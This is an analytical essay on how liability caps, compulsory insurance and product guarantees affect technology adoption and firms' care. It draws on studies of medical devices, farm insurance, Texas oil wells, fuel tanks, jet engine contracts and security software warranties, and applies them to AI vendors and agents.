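In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical device patenting fell in American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. It should have risen if caps encourage new technology. The drop was largest in the fields of medicine where patients sue most often.

The likely explanation is that fear of lawsuits makes doctors want safer equipment. A surgeon who might owe millions for a mistake will pay for a monitor that catches it, but will pay less once the law limits the damages. The cap protected the users of the technology, which gave them less reason to buy devices that prevent harm. In AI, a shop that could lose $400,000 to forged receipts has a strong reason to buy a tool that spots them. A shop with all its losses covered has less reason, unless its insurer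 requires the tool.

This evidence calls for caution because states choose when to pass such laws, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patent counts also measure inventions rather than how many people use them, and Galasso and Luo found no clear effect on the most valuable patents.

Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), concerns the firms that supplied materials for implants. Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont had earned a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. In the early 1990s, it and other big suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices, although the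 suppliers went on inventing new plastics as before. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protected the suppliers from such lawsuits.

Bad publicity may also have frightened patients and investors, which would make the effect of the suppliers' withdrawal look larger than it was. But the mechanism is convincing, and it is the one caps suit best. DuPont could leave the implant market with little loss of revenue, and the people who needed heart valves and pacemakers couldn't easily find another supplier. A similar argument could apply to a firm that earns a fraction of a cent each time a hospital's software calls its language model. It would be harder to make for the vendor of the refund agent, whose whole business is the product that failed.

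### Farmers who got insurance by lottery

In all these cases, lawmakers or courts had reasons for choosing who got protection, which can make it hard to isolate the effect of the protection itself. Two groups of economists avoided this problem by giving insurance to randomly chosen farmers.

In *How Does Risk Management Influence Production Decisions?* (2017), Shawn Cole, Xavier Giné and James Vickery report an experiment with about 1,500 farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They gave some farmers insurance that paid out if too little rain fell, and gave the others cash worth about as much as the policies' expected payout, so that the insured farmers wouldn't also be richer. The insured farmers didn't spend much more in total, but they moved land and money into castor and groundnut, which earn more than food crops in a good year and fail more badly in a dry one.

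Dean Karlan, Robert Osei, Isaac Osei-Akoto and Christopher Udry ran a similar experiment with maize farmers in northern Ghana (*Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, 2014). Some farmers received rainfall insurance, some cash, some both and some neither. Insurance led farmers to spend considerably more on their farms and to plant in riskier ways, while cash alone had a small effect. Farmers could apparently already find the money, but held it back in case the rains failed.

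A hypothetical farm shows why limiting a loss can speed adoption. A safe crop earns $300 whatever the weather. A cash crop earns $600 in three years out of four and loses $100 in the fourth, when there is a drought, for an average of $425. The family needs $200 a year to eat, so it plants the safe crop and gives up an average of $125 a year. An insurance policy that pays $400 in a drought would have a fair price of $100 a year. With that policy, the cash crop brings in $500 in a normal year and $200 in a drought. The family switches because it can now eat even in a drought, though the insurance does not raise the average income from either crop.

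These tests of rainfall insurance are the cleanest evidence that limiting a loss makes people take up something riskier and more rewarding. The insurance paid according to a rain gauge, so farmers gained nothing by neglecting their crops. That makes the tests cleaner but harder to apply to AI, because a guarantee on an AI agent pays when the agent fails, and its users can have some influence on whether it does.

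The farmers also got their policies free. When the team in Ghana later sold the insurance at a fair price, 40% to 50% of farmers bought it, and more bought it after they or people they knew received a payout. So insurance changed what farmers did once they had it, but many wouldn't pay for it until they had seen it pay out.

### What AI buyers say, and what sellers say for them

Nobody seems to have run an experiment offering one group of real firms an AI system with a guarantee and another group the same system without one. The best substitute is to ask firms why they don't use AI.

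Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, did so in 2025, in its yearly survey of businesses with at least ten workers. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, gives the answers of firms that had considered AI and weren't using it. They could choose several reasons:

| Reason | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.31% |
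| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 52.72% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.79% |

More than half is a striking share, and supporters of liability reform can fairly cite it. But these firms were only about 11% of all businesses, so those that named the law were about 6% of the total. Euronews (2026), using an analysis of the same survey, puts that share at 7.51%. Most of the remaining businesses had never considered using AI.

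Those figures give a rough upper limit on how much perfect legal clarity could have raised adoption. One in five EU businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). If it had led every firm that complained about the law to adopt AI, the share would have risen from 20% to between 26% and 28%. The true effect must be smaller, because many of those firms also lacked anyone who knew how to use AI. "Unclear legal consequences" also covers much more than liability for failures. A firm may have been thinking of copyright or the EU's rules on high-risk AI.

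Unclear liability, whatever its other effects, did not stop AI from spreading quickly. The share of businesses using AI rose from 8.1% to 20% in two years, although European law on AI liability was as unsettled at the end as at the start. In Germany the share reached 37% in 2026, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) from Destatis, the national statistics office.

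Limiting the loss may affect what firms use AI for more than whether they adopt it. Of the German firms that use AI, 59% make images, video or audio with it and 54% analyse text, but only 27% automate workflows or decisions, where a mistake costs more. AI use also rises with firm size, from 33% of German firms with 10 to 49 workers to 73% of those with 250 or more. Small firms can least afford a large loss, but they also lack technical departments, which could help explain the gap.

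Interviews suggest the same. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), people from several professions were more optimistic about AI for low-stakes work, and one interviewee explained that judges may avoid it because a wrong decision could hurt them at the next election. Some vendors have promised to compensate law firms for losses caused by a chatbot's errors. That might satisfy the firm, but it can't protect a judge's chances of re-election or restore a lawyer's reputation after a brief full of invented cases. In *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), an interviewee described a project that both sides wanted but that failed because they couldn't agree who would be liable if the algorithm went wrong. Another said firms hardly use AI for really important decisions. These are a few people's accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is.

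Sellers and their advisers make bolder claims. The law firm Faegre Drinker warned in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) that the lack of performance protections in contracts for AI agents "could stall adoption before it even starts". The warning is plausible, but the firm offers no figures and makes money by negotiating contracts. Armilla, which sells guarantees, likewise says they speed up sales, and ElevenLabs says insurance gives its customers confidence. These claims may be true, but all three companies have a commercial interest in making them.

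The one study with a number for insurance comes from a simulation. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, built a market of 300 imaginary firms, four AI vendors and four private insurers, and ran it for 300 simulated days. In each round a firm saw three of the vendors, decided whether to buy, and bargained over terms. An AI agent then attempted office tasks such as clearing out files and drafting emails, and a program turned its mistakes into financial losses. Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance available and three times without, from matching starting points:

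| Average result | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

The simulated losses come from tasks that an agent really attempted, which is better than inventing them. The firms' decisions are weaker evidence, because a small language model, Qwen3-8B, made all of them using profiles that already described each firm's sensitivity to risk. Such firms would be expected to buy more AI when offered cover for their losses. The simulation also holds moral hazard constant, so insured firms never become careless, and the gain in adoption comes without its most obvious drawback. The result is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect but weak evidence of its size.

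### When protection made a difference

Protection worked fastest where the feared loss was many times what the person or firm stood to earn, and where little else stood in the way:

| Case | Feared loss beside earnings | Other obstacles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping-cough vaccine | 200 times the maker's yearly sales | Few; doctors already gave it to nearly every child | More trials, though other policies helped |
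| Implant materials | Lawsuits over a few cents of Teflon | Few; implant makers wanted to buy | Suppliers left, and inventions fell |
| Farms in India and Ghana | A bad year could leave a family short of food | Few; farmers had land and seed | Riskier planting within a season |
| Small aircraft | Claims and legal costs of about a sixth of industry revenue in 1986 | Used planes, prices, recessions | Cessna returned, but the old market didn't |
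| AI in European firms | Small for drafting text, large for moving money | Lack of expertise | Not yet known |

By this pattern, a cap on vendors' liability would do little to spread AI in ordinary business, because most AI vendors already have one and are selling as fast as they can build data centres. A vendor that can lose at most a year's fees isn't in Lederle's position, but its customer may be. The shop with the refund agent lost nearly seven years' fees in a weekend, and the cap left most of that loss with the shop.

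Guarantees and insurance protect the party that still bears the risk, so they have more room than further caps to speed up adoption. They would matter least for uses that have already spread, such as drafting and summarising, and most for payments, medical decisions and other work that firms have so far kept away from AI, where a failure also does the most damage. If protection affects firms using AI as it affected the Indian farmers, total harm could rise even though few new firms start using AI, because those that already use it would hand over their riskiest work.

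## Whether firms take less care when their losses are limited

Wider use of a technology doesn't have to cause more harm if firms become more careful as it spreads. Shavell's theory predicts that firms will become less careful when their losses are limited. Economists have tested that prediction in several industries where a law or court ruling changed how much some firms could lose but not how much similar firms could lose.

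### Texas oil producers who had to insure

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal it to keep it from leaking into groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state must deal with it. A 2001 Texas law required producers to buy private cover, usually a bond, for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much harm bankruptcy protection had been causing.

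The state's regulator had already assigned each firm a month to renew its yearly licence, and the bond requirement applied from a firm's first renewal after the start of March 2002. Firms couldn't choose their month, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had a bond with similar producers that wouldn't need one until later in the year. He could also compare the whole industry before and after the requirement took effect.

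Texas producers ranged from a firm with revenue of $2.3 billion a year to the smallest fifth, which each took in less than $27,000. Sealing a well and cleaning up its site costs about $14,300, or more than half a year's revenue for one of those small firms. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, counted from March to February:

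| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule raised the exit rate by about five percentage points overall, but by almost nothing among the largest firms. Exits then fell below their earlier level, so some of the firms that exited in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway.

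Most oil production continued. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded, while their licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. Many of their wells changed hands. The smallest three-fifths of firms gave up 15.6% of their leases that year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years, and were three times as likely as usual to give up their best leases. Production moved mostly to larger firms with better environmental records.

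For example, suppose a small operator can earn $10,000 a year from a well before accidents and causes $12,000 of expected damage, but has so little money that it expects to pay only $2,000 of that. The well is worth $8,000 a year to it. A solvent and more careful firm would earn $9,000 and cause $4,000 of expected damage, all of which it would pay. The well is worth only $5,000 a year to that firm, so the small operator outbids it. Once the small operator must buy insurance at $12,000 a year, it loses money and sells to the more careful firm, and the expected damage falls by two-thirds.

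Boomhower's environmental results are larger than the fall in production:

| Change after the rule | All firms | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | –65% | –76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | –25% | –33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | –69% | Not known |

The orphan-well figures are the most convincing because the bond applied directly to abandoned wells, and the drop came when the first bonded firms left. The blowout figure is weaker because half the records lacked a reliable link to an operator, so Boomhower could study only statewide totals and couldn't show that small firms accounted for the improvement. With neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%. Exits didn't jump in Louisiana in 2002, which makes a national shock an unlikely explanation. The other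 oil rules Texas changed at the time were mostly procedural.

Fewer violations per lease could mean that small firms became more careful or that careless ones disappeared. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that both happened, and that the producers with the worst environmental records left the market. The public benefits either way, but compulsory insurance may close more careless firms than it reforms.

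The rule's monetary value is uncertain. Exiting firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Boomhower estimates that each orphan well does about $119,900 in damage, which would make the improvement worth nearly $19 million a year. But $109,000 of the damage per well is from groundwater pollution, which he had to estimate from a few confirmed cases. If only methane and the state's cost of sealing the wells are counted, the benefit is about $1.7 million a year.

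The rule also did not end the problem. Inside Climate News reports that Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and more than 159,000 inactive wells that could be orphaned too. A bond pays only up to its face value. If a firm with a $50,000 bond abandons ten wells that cost $14,300 each to seal, the state is $93,000 short.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' waste

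Texas made firms answer for more of the damage they caused, while a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling did the reverse for some large companies. Under Superfund, the federal law on toxic sites, the government can make polluters pay for a clean-up, which costs an average of $43 million per site. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, some regional appeals courts would make its parent company pay when the parent had control over it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court decided that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

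*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where courts had already been lenient. In effect, it compares plants that have the same parent or use the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, the plants with newly protected parents put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

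They then looked for the reason and found that the plants made 15% to 17% fewer improvements to their production processes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, but didn't produce more or hire more people. The ruling therefore reduced care without changing activity, which makes it a cleaner test of care than the Texas rule, under which small firms also produced less.

As the theory predicts, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries closest to insolvency, since a parent's protection only matters when its subsidiary can't pay. Parents in financial trouble, or with older environmental debts, responded most. So did companies whose managers gained from a volatile share price, as people paid in stock options do. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares and options, so this last result may apply to them too.

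An increase of 5% to 9% is small compared with the Texas figures. These were established companies that remained subject to environmental regulation, and the ruling affected only one of several ways they could become liable. Limits on liability do not always have effects as large as those among the smallest oil producers.

One of the Future of Life Institute's draft laws would make whoever has day-to-day control of an AI developer liable for a catastrophe its model causes. This is close to the "actual control" test that the Supreme Court rejected for polluters in *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel's results suggest that such a clause would make parent companies somewhat more careful, especially those whose developer could not pay for a disaster itself.

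### Handing the hazard to a smaller firm

A company can also limit its losses by moving dangerous work to a firm with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for work that makes people ill many years later. The delay gives a firm time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues, and the damages can be large enough to make the effort worthwhile. Ringleb and Wiggins examined which parts of the American economy small firms entered between 1967 and 1980, when the courts changed how they treated such illnesses. In a later book chapter with the same title, they linked the new rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

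Ringleb and Wiggins identified a way for firms to avoid liability, but their evidence is about the structure of industries, and they didn't measure how many more people became ill because firms avoided liability this way. Small firms may also have had other reasons to enter dangerous trades, and a small specialist could even do the work more safely.

Recent research on wells comes closer to measuring the harm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to pass to firms smaller than the seller. One innocent explanation is that a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports some support for this, since wells that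 went to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later than those that hadn't, and wells that went to small firms were the least likely to be sealed. Transferred wells also produced about as much as the others, so the transfers brought no general gain in output to offset the extra risk.

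This kind of comparison can't rule out that sellers pass on the wells that are hardest to seal. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study in which each additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Likewise, the layers may not have caused the pollution, because groups may add layers when a plant is dirty. The *Bestfoods* estimate of 5% to 9% is a better guide because it comes from a change that the companies didn't choose.

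### Bankers with less of their own money at stake

In all these cases the company's losses were limited, but managers' personal losses may matter too, because managers make the decisions. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tested this with bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old marriage law, a husband's creditors could often reach the property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected it, but only in later marriages. So two bankers in the same town could have very different amounts to lose if one had married a year before the new law and the other a year after.

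Banks whose managers married after a law that limited their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made riskier and more fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability fell most, as one would expect if the laws were the cause.

This bears on Trout's hunch that AI founders would behave much the same however much money their companies had at stake. He may be right about company money, but the bankers' decisions did change with their personal liability. An AI founder can lose the value of his shares if the company fails, but the rest of his fortune is usually safe, as a newly married banker's household wealth was after the reforms. Nineteenth-century banks differ greatly from AI companies, though, and a banker deciding on a loan knew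 much better what he was risking than a developer releasing a new model does.

### Fuel tanks at a flat price

The history of underground fuel tanks suggests that how careful a firm is depends more on the price of its insurance than on whether it has any. In the simple theory, insurance should make firms careless because it, too, limits their losses.

From the late 1980s, federal rules required petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. A clean-up could easily cost a small station more than it would ever earn. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to pay for leaks. Owners could join for a flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, and a fuel tax supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims,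 leaving owners to rely on private insurers from July 1995.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, give the prices tank owners then faced. For $1 million of cover, one large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. A leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Some insurers wouldn't cover a twenty-year-old bare steel tank.

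These prices changed which tank it made sense to buy. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one but saved its owner more than $5,300 in present value on premiums over 30 years. Under the state fund, the owner would have saved nothing, because the fee was the same for both.

After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% compared with the neighbouring states. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving roughly $400 million at a typical clean-up cost of $125,000 each. Owners did this mainly by closing or replacing old tanks before they failed.

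Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners had merely stopped reporting leaks to avoid higher premiums, because inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, buyers tested the ground before they bought a station, and hiding a leak could cost $11,000 a day. Michigan also didn't start with better tanks, since its tanks were slightly older than those next door.

Michigan and Texas made small firms more careful with their underground storage tanks by requiring insurance priced according to risk. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that this can work where fines don't, because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy. Insurers could also judge the tanks' risk fairly easily, since bare steel was well known to rust.

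### Limits that did little harm

The evidence from medicine is much more mixed. Many American states cap what a patient can recover for pain and suffering after a doctor's mistake, though usually not for lost earnings or the cost of care.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. In states that limited doctors' liability directly, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering treatment that protected them from lawsuits but did patients little good.

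Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?* (2008) and found that caps on damages led to more procedures and more complications in childbirth. A different reform reduced both by ending or limiting the rule that a patient could collect the whole award from any one defendant, such as a rich hospital, however small its share of the blame. That reform made doctors answer for more of their own mistakes, so both findings fit the theory that people take more care when they bear more of the loss.

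Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black looked at hospitals more broadly in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). They followed five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, and counted preventable events such as infections and objects left inside patients. These became more common than in states without new caps. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals take less care by not replacing a safety nurse or by putting off new equipment. A study that stopped after a year or two could easily have found no increase. This is the best evidence that caps make medicine somewhat more dangerous, and it makes earlier studies of a single group of patients less reassuring.

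The result most favourable to limits comes from Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). They compared non-road accidental deaths across American states between 1981 and 2000. Several reforms that limited liability, including caps on damages for pain and suffering and changes to product-liability law, were associated with fewer deaths. Another, which reduced awards when the victim had insurance, was associated with more. Overall, they estimated that the reforms prevented well over 10,000 deaths.

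Their explanation is that lawsuits raise the price of safety products and services, such as medicines, safety equipment and doctors' visits. If limits on liability make these cheaper, people buy more of them. People may also be more careful when they know they will recover less after an accident. The argument is reasonable and describes the clearest way a cap could reduce total harm. But Rubin and Shepherd inferred it from death rates and didn't observe people buying more safety equipment. States that passed these reforms may have differed from the others in ways that also affected accidents, and many accidental deaths, such as most drownings, have little to do with fear of lawsuits. The result deserves less weight than the Texas or Michigan findings, where a known change affected particular firms on a known date.

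### Why the results differ

The cases differ in who suffers the harm, whether those people can take their business elsewhere, and whether the firm can escape the bill by failing:

| Case | Who suffers | Can they react as customers? | Can the firm escape by failing? | Effect of limiting losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Texas producers | Landowners, neighbours, the state | No | Yes, easily | Many more orphan wells, more violations |
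| Chemical plants | Neighbours | No | The subsidiary can, and its parent survives | 5% to 9% more toxic waste |
| Tanks under flat-fee funds | Neighbours, the state fund | No | Yes, for small stations | More leaks than under priced insurance |
| New England banks | Depositors, shareholders | Yes, but they couldn't see the loans | Yes | Riskier loans, larger losses |
| Hospitals | Patients | A little | Rarely | Small or harmful, depending on the study |
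| Products and services in general | Mostly users | Partly, through price | Varies | Possibly fewer deaths |

Limits on losses consistently went with less care where outsiders were harmed and the firm could fail. The evidence from banks shows that firms can also take less care when the people at risk are customers, if those customers can't see the danger. Few patients can tell a careful hospital from a careless one either, which may be why Zabinski and Black found harm. A cap is most likely to be harmless when users can judge the product and the firm expects to be in business for a long time.

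The size of the limit matters as well. Suppose a hospital's mistake costs a patient $800,000 in care and lost earnings and $600,000 in pain and suffering. A $250,000 cap on damages for pain and suffering reduces the award from $1.4 million to $1.05 million, so the hospital bears three-quarters of the loss. An oil producer that has $30,000 and abandons a well, causing $119,900 of damage, bears a quarter. Under the standard AI contract, the vendor of the refund agent bears $60,000 of the shop's $400,000 loss, or 15%. A vendor's cap therefore removes a larger share of the loss than a typical medical cap does, so studies of hospitals probably understate its effect on care when customers can't judge the product.

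### A rich developer and a small company building on its model

For harm that a developer like Alphabet could pay for many times over, the closest comparison is the largest fifth of Texas oil producers, which already paid for the damage they caused and barely changed their behaviour under the insurance rule. A law that made Alphabet insure against a $1 billion accident would probably change little either. If a law instead shielded Alphabet from claims by outsiders, the better comparison would be the chemical companies, which cut back on prevention even though they had plenty to lose. The same comparison would apply if a rich developer put its riskiest agents in a separate company with few assets. A catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns would put it in the position of a small oil producer, but no such event has tested how AI developers behave.

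Customers of a large developer are more like patients. They have a contract with a solvent firm, return to it, and can see some of its mistakes. Capping their claims should therefore reduce everyday reliability less than it reduces protection against rare failures.

A small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model looks more like the Texas firms that left in 2002. It costs little to start, it can harm people who never dealt with it, and it may own almost nothing. The well transfers also suggest a risk in contracts that push liability from the developer to such companies. When a hazard passes to a firm that can't pay for it, usually somebody else pays or nobody cleans it up. If an AI company closes, its agents could become something like orphan wells, still able to access customers' accounts with nobody left to repair them.

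The comparison between Texas producers and AI start-ups fails in two places. A start-up with good prospects has more to lose by failing than a producer whose well is nearly dry, at least until the start-up's money begins to run out. It also controls less of the danger. A Texas producer could seal its own well, but a small company can't retrain the model it rents, though it can limit how much money an agent may send and require a person to approve unusual payments. Requiring the company to buy insurance would give it more reason to take these precautions. It would not much change the developer's reasons to build a more reliable model, unless the insurer charged more for agents built on less reliable models.

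## Whether guarantees have made products more reliable

Firms tend to take less care when somebody else bears their losses, so a vendor that takes on its customers' losses should take more care. The best evidence that vendors do so comes from jet engines. There is less evidence from software, although some vendors have sold it with guarantees since 2014.

### Airlines that paid by the flying hour

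Rolls-Royce makes and services jet engines, and has offered airlines two ways to pay for the servicing. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour each time it removes an engine and sends it to a workshop for repair or overhaul. Under a performance-based contract, which the company calls Power by the Hour, the airline pays a fee for every hour flown and Rolls-Royce bears the cost of repairs.

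Under a time and materials contract, an engine that breaks down more often can earn its maker more money, because spare parts and repairs are profitable. Under the hourly contract, the maker pays for the repair and may lose fees while the aircraft is out of service. That should encourage better engines, but it may not, because the maker could keep aircraft flying by stocking more spares instead. Its reputation and the safety rules might also make it do its best under either contract. And an airline that no longer pays for repairs might treat its engines more roughly.

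Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, tested the question with Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007. Their main analysis covers 305 engines that airlines had to remove unexpectedly at least once. The engines belonged to 48 customers, and 240 were on the hourly contract and 65 on time and materials. They measured reliability as the hours an engine flew divided by its number of unplanned removals. Such removals are expensive because the repair takes several weeks and a grounded wide-body jet can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

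The answer depends heavily on how one makes the comparison:

| Method | Extra flying hours per unplanned removal under the hourly contract |
|---|---|
| Compare the two averages (6,575 and 6,016 hours) | 559 |
| Also adjust for the engine's age and use, and for its owner | 30, indistinguishable from zero |
| Also correct for the airline's choice of contract | 2,525 |

### Why the simple comparison misleads

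Airlines choose their contract, and an airline that works its engines hard has more reason to want a fixed hourly price. Suppose that without an hourly contract, gently used engines last 8,000 hours between unplanned removals and hard-worked ones last 5,000, and that the contract makes every engine last 30% longer. If hard-worked engines make up 90% of those on the hourly contract and 30% of the rest, the hourly engines average 6,890 hours and the others 7,100, so the contract appears slightly harmful even though it helps every engine.

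Guajardo and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first estimated how likely each engine was to be on the hourly contract, using the size and variety of its owner's fleet, whether the owner was American, and how long ago the engine model came out. Owners of large fleets were more likely to choose it. An airline that chose the contract when these facts suggested it wouldn't probably had some reason missing from the records, such as a plan to fly the engines hard. The second stage estimates reliability and includes a correction for such hidden reasons:

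- **φ(s) ÷ Φ(s)** for an engine on the hourly contract
- **−φ(s) ÷ (1 − Φ(s))** for an engine on time and materials

Here s is the engine's score from the first stage, Φ(s) is the implied probability of the hourly contract, and φ(s) is the height of the standard bell curve at s.

For an engine with an 80% chance of being on the hourly contract, the correction for the owner's hidden traits is 0.35 if the engine is on the contract and −1.40 if it isn't. Each one-unit increase in the correction is associated with 1,674 fewer hours between unplanned removals. The hidden traits therefore lower that time by about 590 hours for an engine on the hourly contract and raise it by about 2,340 hours for one on time and materials. This 2,930-hour difference is large enough to hide a real gain of 2,525 hours from the contract.

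The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 882 to 4,168 hours. Across several versions of the analysis, Guajardo and colleagues estimated that reliability improved by 25% to 40%. With that improvement, an engine would need 20% to 29% fewer unplanned removals for the same flying, and airlines could fly 25% to 40% more before total removals rose.

### How far to trust the engine result

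The correction depends on an assumption that the hidden traits follow a bell curve. Guajardo and colleagues needed this assumption because they used the same four facts about owners and engines in both stages. Ideally, they would also have had something that influenced an airline's choice of contract without affecting how long its engines lasted, like the month of licence renewal for Texas oil producers. They tried three other measures of reliability and found gains of 34% to 44% of the average, but those estimates rely on the same assumption.

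The data are also limited, because most of the 305 engines had only one unplanned removal in five years and there are no records from before and after an airline switched contracts. The result deserves less weight than the Texas and Michigan findings on insurance. Still, the explanation is plausible, since airlines that used their engines hard had an obvious reason to prefer paying by the hour.

Part of the gain seems to come from more scheduled maintenance. Engines on the hourly contract averaged 0.56 planned removals over the five years, against 0.35 for the others. When Guajardo and colleagues stopped adjusting for planned removals, their estimate of the gain rose from 2,525 to 2,968 hours, which suggests that extra scheduled visits account for about 15% of the total. They infer that the rest comes from better work at each visit, such as finding more defects and replacing parts before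 they fail, but they couldn't see what the mechanics did.

Evidence from other contracts of this kind is mixed. In a 2008 aerospace industry survey cited by Guajardo and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had evidence of better performance or lower cost, 36% said they did not, and the rest thought it was too early to tell. Most earlier evaluations had compared simple averages, which would also have missed the effect at Rolls-Royce.

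Rolls-Royce serviced the engines itself, so it could prevent the failures it paid for, whereas an AI start-up can't repair a model it rents. The contract seems to have worked even though it covered repairs and not necessarily the income airlines lost while aircraft were grounded. Guarantees may therefore improve a product without covering a customer's whole loss, as long as each failure costs the vendor a substantial amount.

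### Security software with million-dollar promises

Buyers of security software, like buyers of AI, can't easily tell how well a product works until it fails. In 2014 WhiteHat Security, which audited software, offered to refund a hacked customer's fees and pay the first $250,000 of the costs. Ten months later its founder said the warranty had given the company an edge over its competitors, according to MIT Technology Review. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) lists 21 vendors that had announced such warranties by 2023, 14 of which advertised limits of $1 million or more.

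The contracts promised less than the announcements. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, examined 15 warranties and found that ten offered only to repair or replace a faulty product. The other five paid some of the costs of an attack, but none of the 15 covered regulators' fines or claims by outsiders. These are some of the terms that the two studies describe:

| Product | Advertised limit | What the terms removed |
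|---|---|---|
| Rubrik's back-up service | $5 million | The full sum was only for customers storing 5 petabytes, and those with 500 terabytes or less got $250,000. Threats to leak stolen data didn't count. |
| Protection for computers, from SentinelOne and Sophos | $1 million | The vendor paid at most $1,000 for each infected machine. |
| AsTech's review of source code | $5 million | Attacks through flaws that nobody had publicly reported at the time of the audit didn't count. |
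| A monitoring service | $1 million | Only attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient groups, counted. |
| Another back-up service | $50,000 | Breaches through weak or stolen passwords didn't count. |

Some of these exclusions are reasonable. A back-up can restore files that a criminal has locked but can't stop him from publishing them. The monitoring service's exclusion is harder to defend, because ordinary attackers should be easier to detect than skilled ones. Because of the limit per machine, a company with 100 infected computers could claim at most $100,000 of the advertised $1 million.

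Vendors rarely reveal how often they pay, since, unlike insurers, they don't have to report claims to a regulator. The few statements available suggest that payments are very rare. In 2022 George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said it hadn't paid a claim in the four years since it introduced its warranty, according to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*. Woods and Wolff describe a salesperson at a conference who proudly said the same about another company. Coalition sells cyber insurance, which competes with warranties, and it employs Woods, but the vendors themselves presented these records as good news.

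A record of no claims is more likely to reflect narrow guarantee terms than flawless software. Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 1,000 such businesses would make about 264 claims in four years, and a product that prevented 90% of them would still leave 26. The comparison is rough, because insurance also covers losses such as email fraud that these products aren't meant to stop.

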